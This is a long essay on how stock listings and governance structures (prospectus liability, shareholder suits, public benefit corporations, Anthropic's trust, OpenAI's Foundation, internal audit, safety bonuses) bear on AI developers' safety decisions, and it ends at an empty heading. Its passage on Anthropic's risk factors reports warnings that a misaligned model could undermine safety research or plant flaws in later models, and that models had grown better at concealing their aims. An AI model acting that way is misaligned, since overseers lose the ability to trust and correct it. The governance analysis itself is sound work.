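A listed company publishes audited accounts once a year and less detailed, unaudited ones in between. It describes its main risks in the prospectus and updates them in later reports. It must also report some events promptly, such as a cyberattack, which it has four business days to report once it decides that the attack matters to investors. If the prospectus contains an important false statement, buyers can recover their losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The directors and the banks that managed the sale may have to pay too, unless they show that they checked the document carefully.

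Most of these duties depend on materiality. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how large it would be. Suppose Larkfield, the invented start-up, is now worth $20 billion and finds a flaw in its model that has a 10% chance of helping criminals do $5 billion of harm to strangers. If the victims could never trace the crime to the model, Larkfield might lose only $20 million. The expected cost to its shareholders is then $2 million, or 0.01% of the company's value, and a lawyer could reasonably advise Larkfield not to disclose the flaw. A second flaw endangers nobody but has a 10% chance of costing Larkfield $2 billion in sales. Its expected cost is 1% of the company's value, so it would be much harder to leave out.

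Larger companies can leave larger harms out of their disclosures, because whether a loss is material depends partly on the company's size. Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion after its listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so an accident that cost it $1 billion would destroy less than 0.1% of its value. The accident could still be material if it frightened customers or regulators.

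Securities law can cover harm to people who don't own a company's shares, if that harm matters to investors. In 2018, Alphabet knew that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data, but it told investors in a quarterly report that its risks had not materially changed. Shareholders sued after the Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw and the share price fell. An appeals court let the case continue in 2021, because a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million, which went to shareholders and their lawyers, not to the users.

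Companies don't have to volunteer every material fact, though. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in a case about the infrastructure company Macquarie, that a company violates the main anti-fraud rule by leaving something out only if the omission makes its other statements misleading. Outside a prospectus, a developer that publishes no test results may face less legal risk than one that publishes some and leaves out the worst.

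Securities law requires outside auditors to check a public company's accounts, but it has no similar requirement for an outsider to assess how a developer tests its models. In its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus from June 2026, SpaceX told investors that an outside auditor would assess its financial controls every year from its second annual report onwards. It admitted that these controls did not yet meet all the required standards.

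### The risks that SpaceX and Anthropic named

SpaceX wrote mostly about harmful content and the law. It told investors that two modes of its chatbot Grok, "Spicy" for images and "Unhinged" for voice, brought heightened risks, including nonconsensual or exploitative imagery. It disclosed that authorities in the United States and abroad were investigating whether people had used its AI to make sexualised images of children. It also faced proposed class actions over such images and had previously lost access to some markets.

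This was a real gain in disclosure from a company that had answered journalists' questions about the same images with "Legacy Media Lies". *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) describes the original filing as one of the most significant views yet of the legal issues in running a frontier AI platform.

SpaceX was much vaguer about dangers that had not yet led to investigations. It acknowledged that people might use its AI for cyberattacks or in ways that threaten others' safety, and that it might not find every fault in time. But its AI risk factors did not mention a model escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. Three months later, Musk backed Amodei's call for AI companies to slow down.

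SpaceX also warned that laws such as those in California and New York could delay or halt new systems, or force it to remove Grok's "less constrained modes". It did not list its own safety tests as a possible cause of delay.

On 9 June, days before the listing, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and SpaceX, alleging that he lost his job for raising safety concerns. One concern was that Grok could help spread information about weapons of mass destruction, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Neither company had commented when that report appeared. If Kim did warn managers about weapons, xAI knew of a specific concern that SpaceX left out of its risk factors.

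Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people within the company share this concern. The company warned that because its models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, a misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce flaws into later models. It added that its models had become better at concealing their aims, which might make their alignment harder to measure. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

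Anthropic told investors that its caution could affect its products. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the company decides case by case whether to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, notes that a specialist team checks each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers.

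The most specific warning appeared in an amendment on 2 November, a week after the original filing. Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Meeting that definition could trigger extra safety rules. Rijo describes the amendment mainly as an update to the accounts, so it is unclear whether the SEC, the company's lawyers or new internal estimates prompted Anthropic to add the warning.

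| | SpaceX, June 2026 | Anthropic, October and November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the risk factors | Just under 40 pages, which also cover rockets and satellites | About 94 pages |
| Worst AI dangers named | Exploitative images, cyberattacks and threats to people's safety | Catastrophe or human extinction |
| Safety-related reason for a delay | New laws and regulators' decisions | The company's own assessment of a model |
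| Most specific disclosure | Two modes of Grok and several investigations | A threshold in its safety framework that it may soon reach |

Readers disagree about how candid Anthropic was in its S-1. Nolan called its warnings perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company preparing to go public. Mowshowitz objected that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary problem. Both can be right, because Nolan was comparing Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz was judging the filing against the danger itself. Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who read only that AI "could pose" existential risks would be unlikely to guess that his estimate was so high.

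An article on the website The State of AI argues that a warning in a prospectus means more than one in an essay, because the company can be liable for what it tells investors. But liability mainly discourages companies from understating dangers. A long list of warnings helps defend them against later lawsuits, so they have a reason to mention every danger in general terms. Investors may learn within months whether the warning about the safety framework was correct, so it is better evidence of candour than the one about extinction.

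OpenAI's draft is still confidential, so its risk factors are not available for comparison. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question in September of how lawyers for OpenAI and Anthropic would describe the risk of civilisation ending in an offering document, but so far only Anthropic has had to publish its wording.

### Pressure and scrutiny after a listing

Quarterly accounts make the cost of caution easier to see. Rijo reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The main causes were expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion charge for matching donations. If a delayed release had reduced that revenue by 5%, or about $848 million, and costs had stayed the same, the loss would have been two and a half times as large, and analysts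 would have asked why. Such pressure may explain why injuries were more common at companies that only just met their profit forecasts.

Employees who are paid in shares have a financial reason to care about the share price. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each. A 5% fall in the share price would reduce the average holding by about $2 million. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reasons to put pressure on the company.

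Employees already owned these shares before the listing, but now they can see the price every day and sell more easily. Employees other than founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Being able to sell may help safety, because someone who has sold millions of dollars of stock can better afford to resign or object to a release.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Eleven days later he announced the six-week delay in training. That delay did not hold back a finished product, so it is still unclear whether Anthropic would keep the promise if doing so meant delaying a release.

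Investors can also ask useful questions. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, analysts wanted to know about safety incidents, testing and monitoring, and whether stronger safeguards might slow releases or limit how Anthropic makes money from its best models. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have an even stronger reason to look for problems that a company has hidden. As with analysts' attention to workplace injuries, this scrutiny is most likely to help where the danger could also cost shareholders money.

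The best evidence on what listing itself does to a company comes from Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). Companies often list just after a breakthrough, so they might look less inventive afterwards even if listing had no effect. Bernstein therefore took American companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003 and compared those that went ahead with those that withdrew. Companies were more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq index fell in the two months after they filed. Such a fall has little to do with how inventive any one company is, so it split similar companies into the two groups almost at random.

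Going public reduced the quality of companies' patents by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them, but did not change the number of patents. Skilled inventors left and those who stayed did less original work, although the companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from others. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from investors, which suggests that market pressure was part of the cause.

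Bernstein's results can't show that going public harms safety research in the same way as innovation, though both take a long time to pay off. Citations don't measure how carefully a company tests its products, and much good safety work is routine checking that nobody would patent. The companies he studied were also much smaller than Anthropic and faced different dangers. The departures may be the most relevant finding, since experienced safety researchers could leave a developer once they are free to sell their shares.

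### What outvoted shareholders can do

Insiders hold most of the general votes at both SpaceX and Anthropic, which makes each a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Controlled companies do not need a majority of independent directors on the board, or independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay. They do need a fully independent audit committee. The exemptions matter less at Anthropic, where a trust elects most of the board.

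Shareholders who can't win a vote can sometimes bring a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf. The company receives any money they win. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, pension funds accused Boeing's directors of failing to oversee safety. A Delaware judge let the main claim go ahead in 2021. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with relevant safety or engineering experience. The suit gave other boards a reason to ask about safety before an accident.

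A similar suit would be extremely difficult at SpaceX, which is incorporated in Texas. Its bylaws require shareholders to own a combined 3% of the company to bring a derivative suit, which was about $53 billion of stock at the listing price. To win, they would generally have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. SpaceX also requires shareholders to bring almost all disputes, including federal securities claims, before a Texas business court. If another court refuses to transfer a case there, the dispute goes to arbitration. SpaceX acknowledges that its position on federal claims is untested, and the SEC can still bring its own cases. But these rules greatly weaken the threat of private lawsuits, one of the main ways listing is supposed to encourage honesty.

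At Anthropic, outside shareholders who want to enforce the trust agreement must together have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year, and must keep them throughout the case. Someone who first bought shares at the listing therefore could not enforce the agreement before November 2027. Sharma points out that these requirements do not restrict every kind of shareholder lawsuit.

Shareholders can also propose a vote, usually on whether to ask the company for a report. In December 2023, about 21% of votes at Microsoft supported a proposal from the investment firm Arjuna Capital for a report on AI-generated misinformation. Similar proposals received about 17% at Meta and 18% at Alphabet in 2024. In December 2024, about 36% of votes at Microsoft supported a proposal for more information about where the company gets its AI training data. None of these proposals passed, and none called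 for longer testing of models.

Microsoft's results are not directly comparable with those of the other two companies, because Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. If Meta's founder opposed the proposal with 61% of the votes, the 17% support it received would amount to about 44% of everyone else's votes. A board that wants to keep outside investors might take that level of support seriously, even though the founder can ignore it.

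SpaceX has made such proposals nearly impossible. The federal rule in force at the time of those votes allowed someone who had held $2,000 of stock for three years to submit one. SpaceX requires proposers to have held 3% of the voting shares, again worth about $53 billion, for six months. They must also ask holders of at least 67% of the voting power for support, which has to include Musk because he has about 82%.

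Shareholders' remaining option is to sell. If enough of them sell, the share price falls, which makes it more expensive for a developer to raise money and pay staff in shares. But when a shareholder sells because of a safety concern, the buyer usually worries less about it.

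## Can a benefit charter, a trust or a nonprofit parent withstand the pressure?

Outside shareholders can do little to make SpaceX or Anthropic more careful. Anthropic has given part of that job to a trust that elects most of its directors, and OpenAI has given part of it to a nonprofit that appoints all of its directors. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations (PBCs).

### What Delaware's law requires

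The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. According to its S-1, the benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain powerful AI responsibly so that humanity gains in the long run.

The law lets directors decide how much each interest counts. They comply if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. In the earlier example of a $100 billion developer, waiting cost the company a net $1.5 billion and benefited society by $3.5 billion. A PBC's directors could wait and openly give the safety of strangers as their reason, or they could weigh the danger, decide that customers needed the model now, and release it. A court would probably accept either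 decision.

An ordinary board can often wait too, if it can argue that the delay helps the company in the long run. The legal form matters more when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much more than the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing would have breached their duties, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A PBC's directors could have considered what he would do with the platform. The board of an AI developer that is a PBC could likewise refuse a high bid from a careless buyer.

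Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. At a listed company, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, the threshold is about 24,000 shares. Many funds could meet it, but a fund is more likely to complain about lost profits than about a rushed release. Someone injured by a model may be able to sue over the injury, but not over the directors' failure to consider it.

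A PBC's status isn't permanent either. If the board proposes it, a majority of the votes can convert the company to an ordinary corporation, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. Listed PBCs also offer little precedent for Anthropic, since the ones ABC News names, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the software company Veeva, are much smaller. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

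### Anthropic's five kinds of shares

Anthropic has separated the right to profits from the right to vote more thoroughly than most companies with dual-class shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | 49.9% of general votes, divided among all Class A shares | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
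| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect three directors | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of the other four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

The founders keep their 50.1% of the votes however many other shares Anthropic issues. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast those votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so a single cautious founder can't block the rest. If no majority agrees, the votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares. The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

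The founders' votes also don't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of Anthropic, and that each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. After doing so, they would own about 2% between them. If a decision then destroyed $10 billion of the company's value, the seven would lose around $200 million in total. Bebchuk and Kastiel's inequality implies that with so small a stake, they would risk less of their own money by following their own judgement, whether they wanted to delay a model or to hurry it.

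One of the trust's five seats was empty at the listing. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Zinner explains that trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Investors therefore have no vote on who joins. But the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

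The trust's majority on the board is so narrow that one empty seat removes it. In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a board on which the trust had filled only three of its four seats, because the trustees had not replaced Jay Kreps after he resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investors' representative. If the two groups had disagreed, the vote would have been tied, and the charter then in force let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break ties. The trustees could have prevented this at any time by filling the seat.

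### Who can override the trust?

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it had designed the trust so that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

A passage from an older version of the charter, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, sets one threshold at 75% of the votes of most preferred shares and an alternative at 85% of all general votes, not counting the trust's. AI Lab Watch was unsure whether this was the override that Anthropic had described. By October 2026 the charter had changed, and loops found nothing in it that let shareholders override the trust. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. loops inferred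 that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

The listing gave the founders and employees a larger role in any override of the trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that together they can overrule it. The employees' Class E shares are meant for such votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the shares as voting on specified protections, and *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reported a plan to use them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

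The required majority decides whether outside investors have any say over the trust's future. If the old threshold of 85% of general votes still applied, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes on top of their own 50.1%, so a large group of investors could save the trust. If the founders needed only the employees' support, investors could neither save nor abolish it. In both cases the founders could block a change they disliked, because the other shareholders have only 49.9% of the general votes.

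Employees may therefore decide whether the trust survives a serious dispute. Their shares give them a reason to resist a costly delay, but they are also most likely to know whether the trustees' fears are justified.

### OpenAI after the profit caps

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 created a company to raise money. It capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment for the first round and at lower multiples for later rounds. The nonprofit would get anything above the cap.

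In late 2024, OpenAI announced plans to replace this structure. Weiss describes an open letter from critics the following April, *Not for Private Gain*, to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its signatories, who included three Nobel laureates, asked the officials to stop the plan, which would have moved control of the business from the nonprofit to the company itself and reportedly removed the caps. In May, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

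The restructuring went ahead in October 2025 on those terms. OpenAI's business became a PBC with ordinary shares and no caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove every director. An agreement with California's attorney general also gave the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

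Delaware's attorney general announced a further condition that goes well beyond ordinary PBC law. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. In the $100 billion example, they could not cite the $1.5 billion as a reason to release the model. They could still argue that releasing it would serve the mission better, so the rule doesn't guarantee that they would hold it back.

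Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued over its turn towards profit, accusing it of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given money. During the trial, former directors testified that Altman had misled them. A federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). The verdict left the new structure in place, but it concerned OpenAI's conduct towards Musk and does not show whether the Safety and Security Committee would ever stop a release.

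### When the overseers want to wait

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive wants to release a model on Monday, and the trustees would want two more months of tests. The trustees might not learn of the plan in time. They receive advance notice of some major actions, and loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and a majority of the shares changing hands. It is unclear whether an ordinary release counts. Popular AI reports that the S-1 denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they could not order the delay themselves.

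The trustees would have to rely on the directors they had chosen. If all four wanted to delay the release, they could outvote the other three and, if necessary, dismiss the chief executive. However, Gioino reported in June that some board decisions needed more than a simple majority, and four votes would not be enough if either of these is such a decision. If one of the four sided with management, the release would go ahead by four votes to three. The trustees could remove that director, but probably not by Monday. All of this assumes that the question reaches the board, and Frazier knew of no explicit rule requiring that it does.

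The first steps are clearer at OpenAI, where Altman or his delegate decides whether to release the model and the Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. Under another of Delaware's conditions, the committee's chair, the machine learning professor Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings and receives the safety information given to directors. He should therefore hear of a dispute earlier than Anthropic's trustees would.

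If management released the model anyway, the Foundation could replace the company's directors, and the new board could dismiss Altman. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them would be voting on whether to remove themselves. The attorneys general could go to court to enforce their conditions, though a court might act too late to prevent harm from a model already in use.

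| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who should hear of the dispute? | The trustees, if the release counts as a major action | The committee's chair, who receives the board's safety information |
| Who can stop the release? | A majority of the board | The Safety and Security Committee, or the board |
| Who can remove the directors? | The trust can remove its four; shareholders, mainly the founders, elect the other three | The Foundation can remove all of them |
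| Who can weaken the overseers? | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree to change their conditions |
| What remains uncertain? | Whether a release must go to the board | Whether directors who serve on both boards would support the committee |

OpenAI's committee has the more direct power, but Anthropic's trustees have less to lose by using theirs. The trust has no share in the profits, while the Foundation funds its charitable work largely from the value of its 26% stake in OpenAI. If waiting cost a company $1.5 billion, a nonprofit with a 26% stake would lose $390 million it could have spent on causes such as medical research. Ellen Aprill, the law professor, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

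### Why the overseers might give in

Weiss doubts that such structures protect the public. A start-up depends on whoever supplies its money and computers, so even overseers who care only about the public may give in if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's board yielded to this pressure in November 2023, when the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

This objection is less convincing when a company can afford to wait. Anthropic had ample cash even before it listed, so a director could ask to delay a model by two more months without threatening the company's survival. The director's position would be much weaker if the delay were two years and rivals were selling similar models.

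Weiss also argues that unsafe decisions can result from honest mistakes as well as greed, and that overseers who know less about the product than the founders may make more of these mistakes. Anthropic's trustees have experience in global health, national security, economics and physics, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The objection applies less to OpenAI's committee under Kolter. The Foundation also appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as a director in September 2026, and he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

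Profit caps have a different weakness. An investor can make money in ways the cap doesn't cover. Weiss notes that large technology companies often invest to gain early access to a technology or to sell their own services to the start-up. Microsoft did both at OpenAI, and a cap on investment returns would not have limited what OpenAI paid it for computing. A cap can still make a venture fund with no other business less eager for growth, but Weiss thinks it can also make the fund less willing to pay for safety.

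Finally, unusual structures may deter the investors and employees that a careful developer needs. Weiss worries that society would lose if responsible companies could not compete. SoftBank insisted that OpenAI restructure before receiving the last $22.5 billion, and neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati copied OpenAI's structure when they left to found their own companies. Both facts support his concern. But Anthropic kept its trust and still held a record share sale. A company in high demand among investors can probably impose terms that an ordinary start-up could not.

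*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), by Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, was published two weeks after Altman returned to OpenAI. Tallarita argued that even creative governance structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive, because a company with a social mission still needs capital and staff. He added that making directors independent of shareholders removes one pressure on them without giving them a reason to serve the public. If he is right, a company can drift from its mission without voting to abandon it, because each compromise looks necessary at the time.

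In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described one way this happens, which they called "amoral drift". Suppose a company spends money on a precaution that its shareholders support, and a bidder offers a higher price for the shares because it plans to drop the precaution. Each small shareholder knows their own decision will hardly affect the outcome, so they sell, and the precaution disappears even though most of them wanted to keep it. Anthropic's founders can prevent this kind of takeover because nobody can buy a majority of the general votes from the public.

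These structures can't so easily prevent drift in the company's own decisions. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, the same month that, according to Zinner, the trust gained its current right to elect four directors. The trustees may have agreed that the old promise no longer made sense, so the change doesn't prove that they gave in. But it does show that a company can weaken its commitments even when disinterested people choose a majority of its board. OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during its restructuring.

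### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Overseers can also fail when they use their power. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose work Gioino describes, know of only one other company that gave people responsible for a mission the power to overrule investors in this way. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who would protect the brand's social mission and choose their own successors.

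In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected. Several American states sold almost $1 billion of their pension funds' Unilever investments, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months, though other events may have contributed. In 2022, Unilever overruled the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream. Unilever later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the company.

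Fried thinks OpenAI's board made the same kind of mistake in 2023. In his account, the directors thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe company, but he returned, they left, and several researchers who worried about safety also left. WilmerHale found that product safety did not cause Altman's dismissal, which makes the comparison less exact, but the directors did lose their influence by dismissing him.

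Fried's preferred remedy is to let investors remove the overseers. He told Fortune in June that the threat of removal made Anthropic's trust workable, because trustees who fear it would push the company in a certain direction but "can't go too far". The founders have since received their 50.1%, so outside investors can no longer make that threat without them.

The remedy would work better in small disputes than in large ones. Trustees who could be removed might still win a delay that cost shareholders $200 million, because nobody would fight to remove them over that amount. They would be most at risk of removal when a delay cost tens of billions, and a delay is most likely to cost that much when a developer's most valuable model is also its most dangerous.

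Ben & Jerry's is also a poor guide to how long an AI developer's overseers need to hold out. Its directors wanted a permanent change, which gave Unilever a year to find a way around them. A committee that delays a model for six weeks while engineers fix a flaw may achieve its purpose before anyone can organise against it.

### How the designers and the signatories answer

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) is an account of Anthropic's trust by the lawyers who drafted it. They had been the company's outside counsel, so they were hardly neutral. They wrote that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and wanted experts with no financial stake to choose a growing share of the directors. The trust would choose one of five directors at first, and more over time or as the company raised more money.

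Anthropic's explanation answers part of Weiss's argument about competence. The company expected trustees to choose good directors, not to judge each model. Those directors would balance profit and the public good at "key junctures", when a decision could affect people far beyond Anthropic. They can question staff and read test results that the trustees never see. This division of work is sensible if the trustees can recognise good directors, but it puts the trustees, who have no financial stake, a step further from the decision to release a model. As for the risk of deterring investors, the supermajority override gave them a way out of the arrangement if the experiment went badly.

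*Not for Private Gain* disputes the charge that formal rights achieve little. It argues that a nonprofit's duty to its mission is worth protecting because attorneys general can enforce it, whereas a company can quietly drop a promise it has made to itself. Events partly supported this argument. OpenAI had more money and better-known backers than its critics. It still gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control after talks with the two attorneys general, although investors succeeded in removing the caps on their returns.

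After OpenAI changed course in May 2025, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI adviser who helped lead the campaign, asked whether the company's commercial goals would remain legally subordinate to its mission. Under Delaware's condition, they must on safety and security, but on everything else the directors may balance the mission against profit. The condition could also change later. Fried told Fortune that if the structure made it hard to list at a good price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI go back to the attorneys general and ask them to modify the agreement.

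## What checks can boards, investors and employees add?

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can object to a release only if they hear about a danger in time, and most of what they hear comes from the executives they oversee. Boards, investors and employees could give them better information, or object themselves, without waiting for a new law.

### Staff and auditors who answer to the board

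Outside directors work part-time and rely heavily on what executives choose to tell them. A board can set up a risk committee with its own staff, who would read the raw test results and question the people who ran the tests. Setting up the committee requires only a vote of the directors, though a founder with most of the shareholder votes could later replace the directors who supported it.

Strong, independent risk departments seem to have helped American banks during the financial crisis. The economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found in 2013 that banks whose risk departments were stronger and more independent before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. But bad loans hurt the bank that makes them, while much of the harm from an AI model would fall on people outside the company.

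A committee of managers is a weaker check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 90% for having a risk committee at management level. The committee consisted of four senior managers, including the general counsel, and a chief executive could probably overrule them. The same developer scored 0% on whether it named a person responsible for each risk. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, NASA sets a stricter standard by having a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check any software whose failure could endanger astronauts.

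*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that directors also get information from internal auditors, employees who examine how well a company manages its risks and report directly to the board. If the chief risk officer tells directors that a model is safe enough, the head of audit advises them on how far to trust that judgement.

For example, a safety framework may require a pause when safeguards are too weak. Because a pause is very expensive, the staff who apply the rule have a strong reason to decide that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors could attend their meetings, interview them and check whether they followed the framework or only completed the required steps as a formality. They could also ask which dangerous abilities nobody had tested. This would make it harder to hide the kind of shortcuts that Austin's model predicts.

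Schuett cites research from other industries that links internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But he found no public information showing that any frontier AI developer had an internal audit team, so he had no evidence of how well one would work there. He also warns that audits could delay releases. If auditors had found flaws in the six months of safety work before GPT-4's release, repeating that work could have added weeks or months. Executives might also find informal ways to influence the auditors, and few people understand both auditing and AI.

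Timing is another problem. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss two or three releases in between. They compare three kinds of audit:

| What auditors examine | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's abilities and safeguards | Finds dangers most directly | Goes out of date quickly and can hold up a release |
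| Monitoring, security and access controls | Shows whether protections work in daily use | Requires access to sensitive systems |
| Who makes decisions and who can override them | Costs least and stays valid longest | Can miss a dangerous model |

A developer could audit its decision-making once a year and check before every release that staff had completed the required tests. Gomez and colleagues also suggest combining a permanent head of audit with outside specialists. This would bring in scarce skills while limiting how many outsiders see the company's secrets.

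Written release criteria are useful partly because they give auditors a standard to check against. The framework that scored 0% for named risk owners scored 75% for release criteria, because it required the company to restrict a model if its safeguards fell short. Under such a rule, staff who want a delay only have to show that the model failed to meet the criteria, not that waiting is worth the money. Management can adopt the criteria without anyone else's approval, but it can usually weaken them the same way, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

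Naming the person who makes the final decision would make it harder to blame a committee afterwards. It could also lead that person to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. They suggest judging whether the decision was reasonable at the time instead of whether it turned out well.

### Paying executives for safety

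A board can tie part of an executive's pay to safety, as many mining and energy companies do. On average, 12% of executive pay in those industries depended on environmental, health and safety measures, according to a 2015 Bloomberg analysis cited by EHS Daily Advisor.

Executives whose bonuses depend partly on safety can lose little money even after a death. Two workers at the British mining company UK Coal died in separate accidents in 2009. SHP's *Directors’ bonuses cut after miner deaths* reports that the chief executive and another director lost the safety part of their bonuses, one of five parts. If all five had equal weight, the deaths cost each man at most a fifth of his possible bonus.

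Safety bonuses can also reward the wrong thing. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. The company still paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010 and called it their best year ever for safety, because the overall rate of recorded incidents was low. The executives gave the money to the victims' families after public criticism. The rate mostly counted minor injuries, so it didn't reflect the catastrophe. AI developers would face the same problem if they counted every incident equally.

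Bonuses for low injury counts may discourage workers from reporting injuries without making work safer. SHRM's *Tying safety performance to incentive pay can backfire* explains that the US workplace safety regulator would see a cash bonus based on past injuries as a possible incentive not to report them. It contrasts such bonuses with rewards for preventive work, such as reporting a near miss. An AI developer could reward executives for completing planned tests or fixing flaws quickly, but the executives might then plan easier tests.

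Removing a reward for risk may work better than adding one for safety. HR Grapevine (2025) describes research co-authored by Monika Tarsalewska on a regulatory change that discouraged companies from paying chief executives in stock options. Options gain value when the share price rises but can't be worth less than zero, so they encourage executives to take risks. Tarsalewska says the change led to fewer workplace violations of health, safety and labour laws, which are different from harm to the public.

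None of this evidence shows that safety bonuses reduce serious accidents, and such bonuses would hardly affect a very rich founder. At the offer price, each of Anthropic's founders held shares worth roughly $20 billion, so a $5 million bonus would equal 0.025% of that.

### Why investors seldom insist

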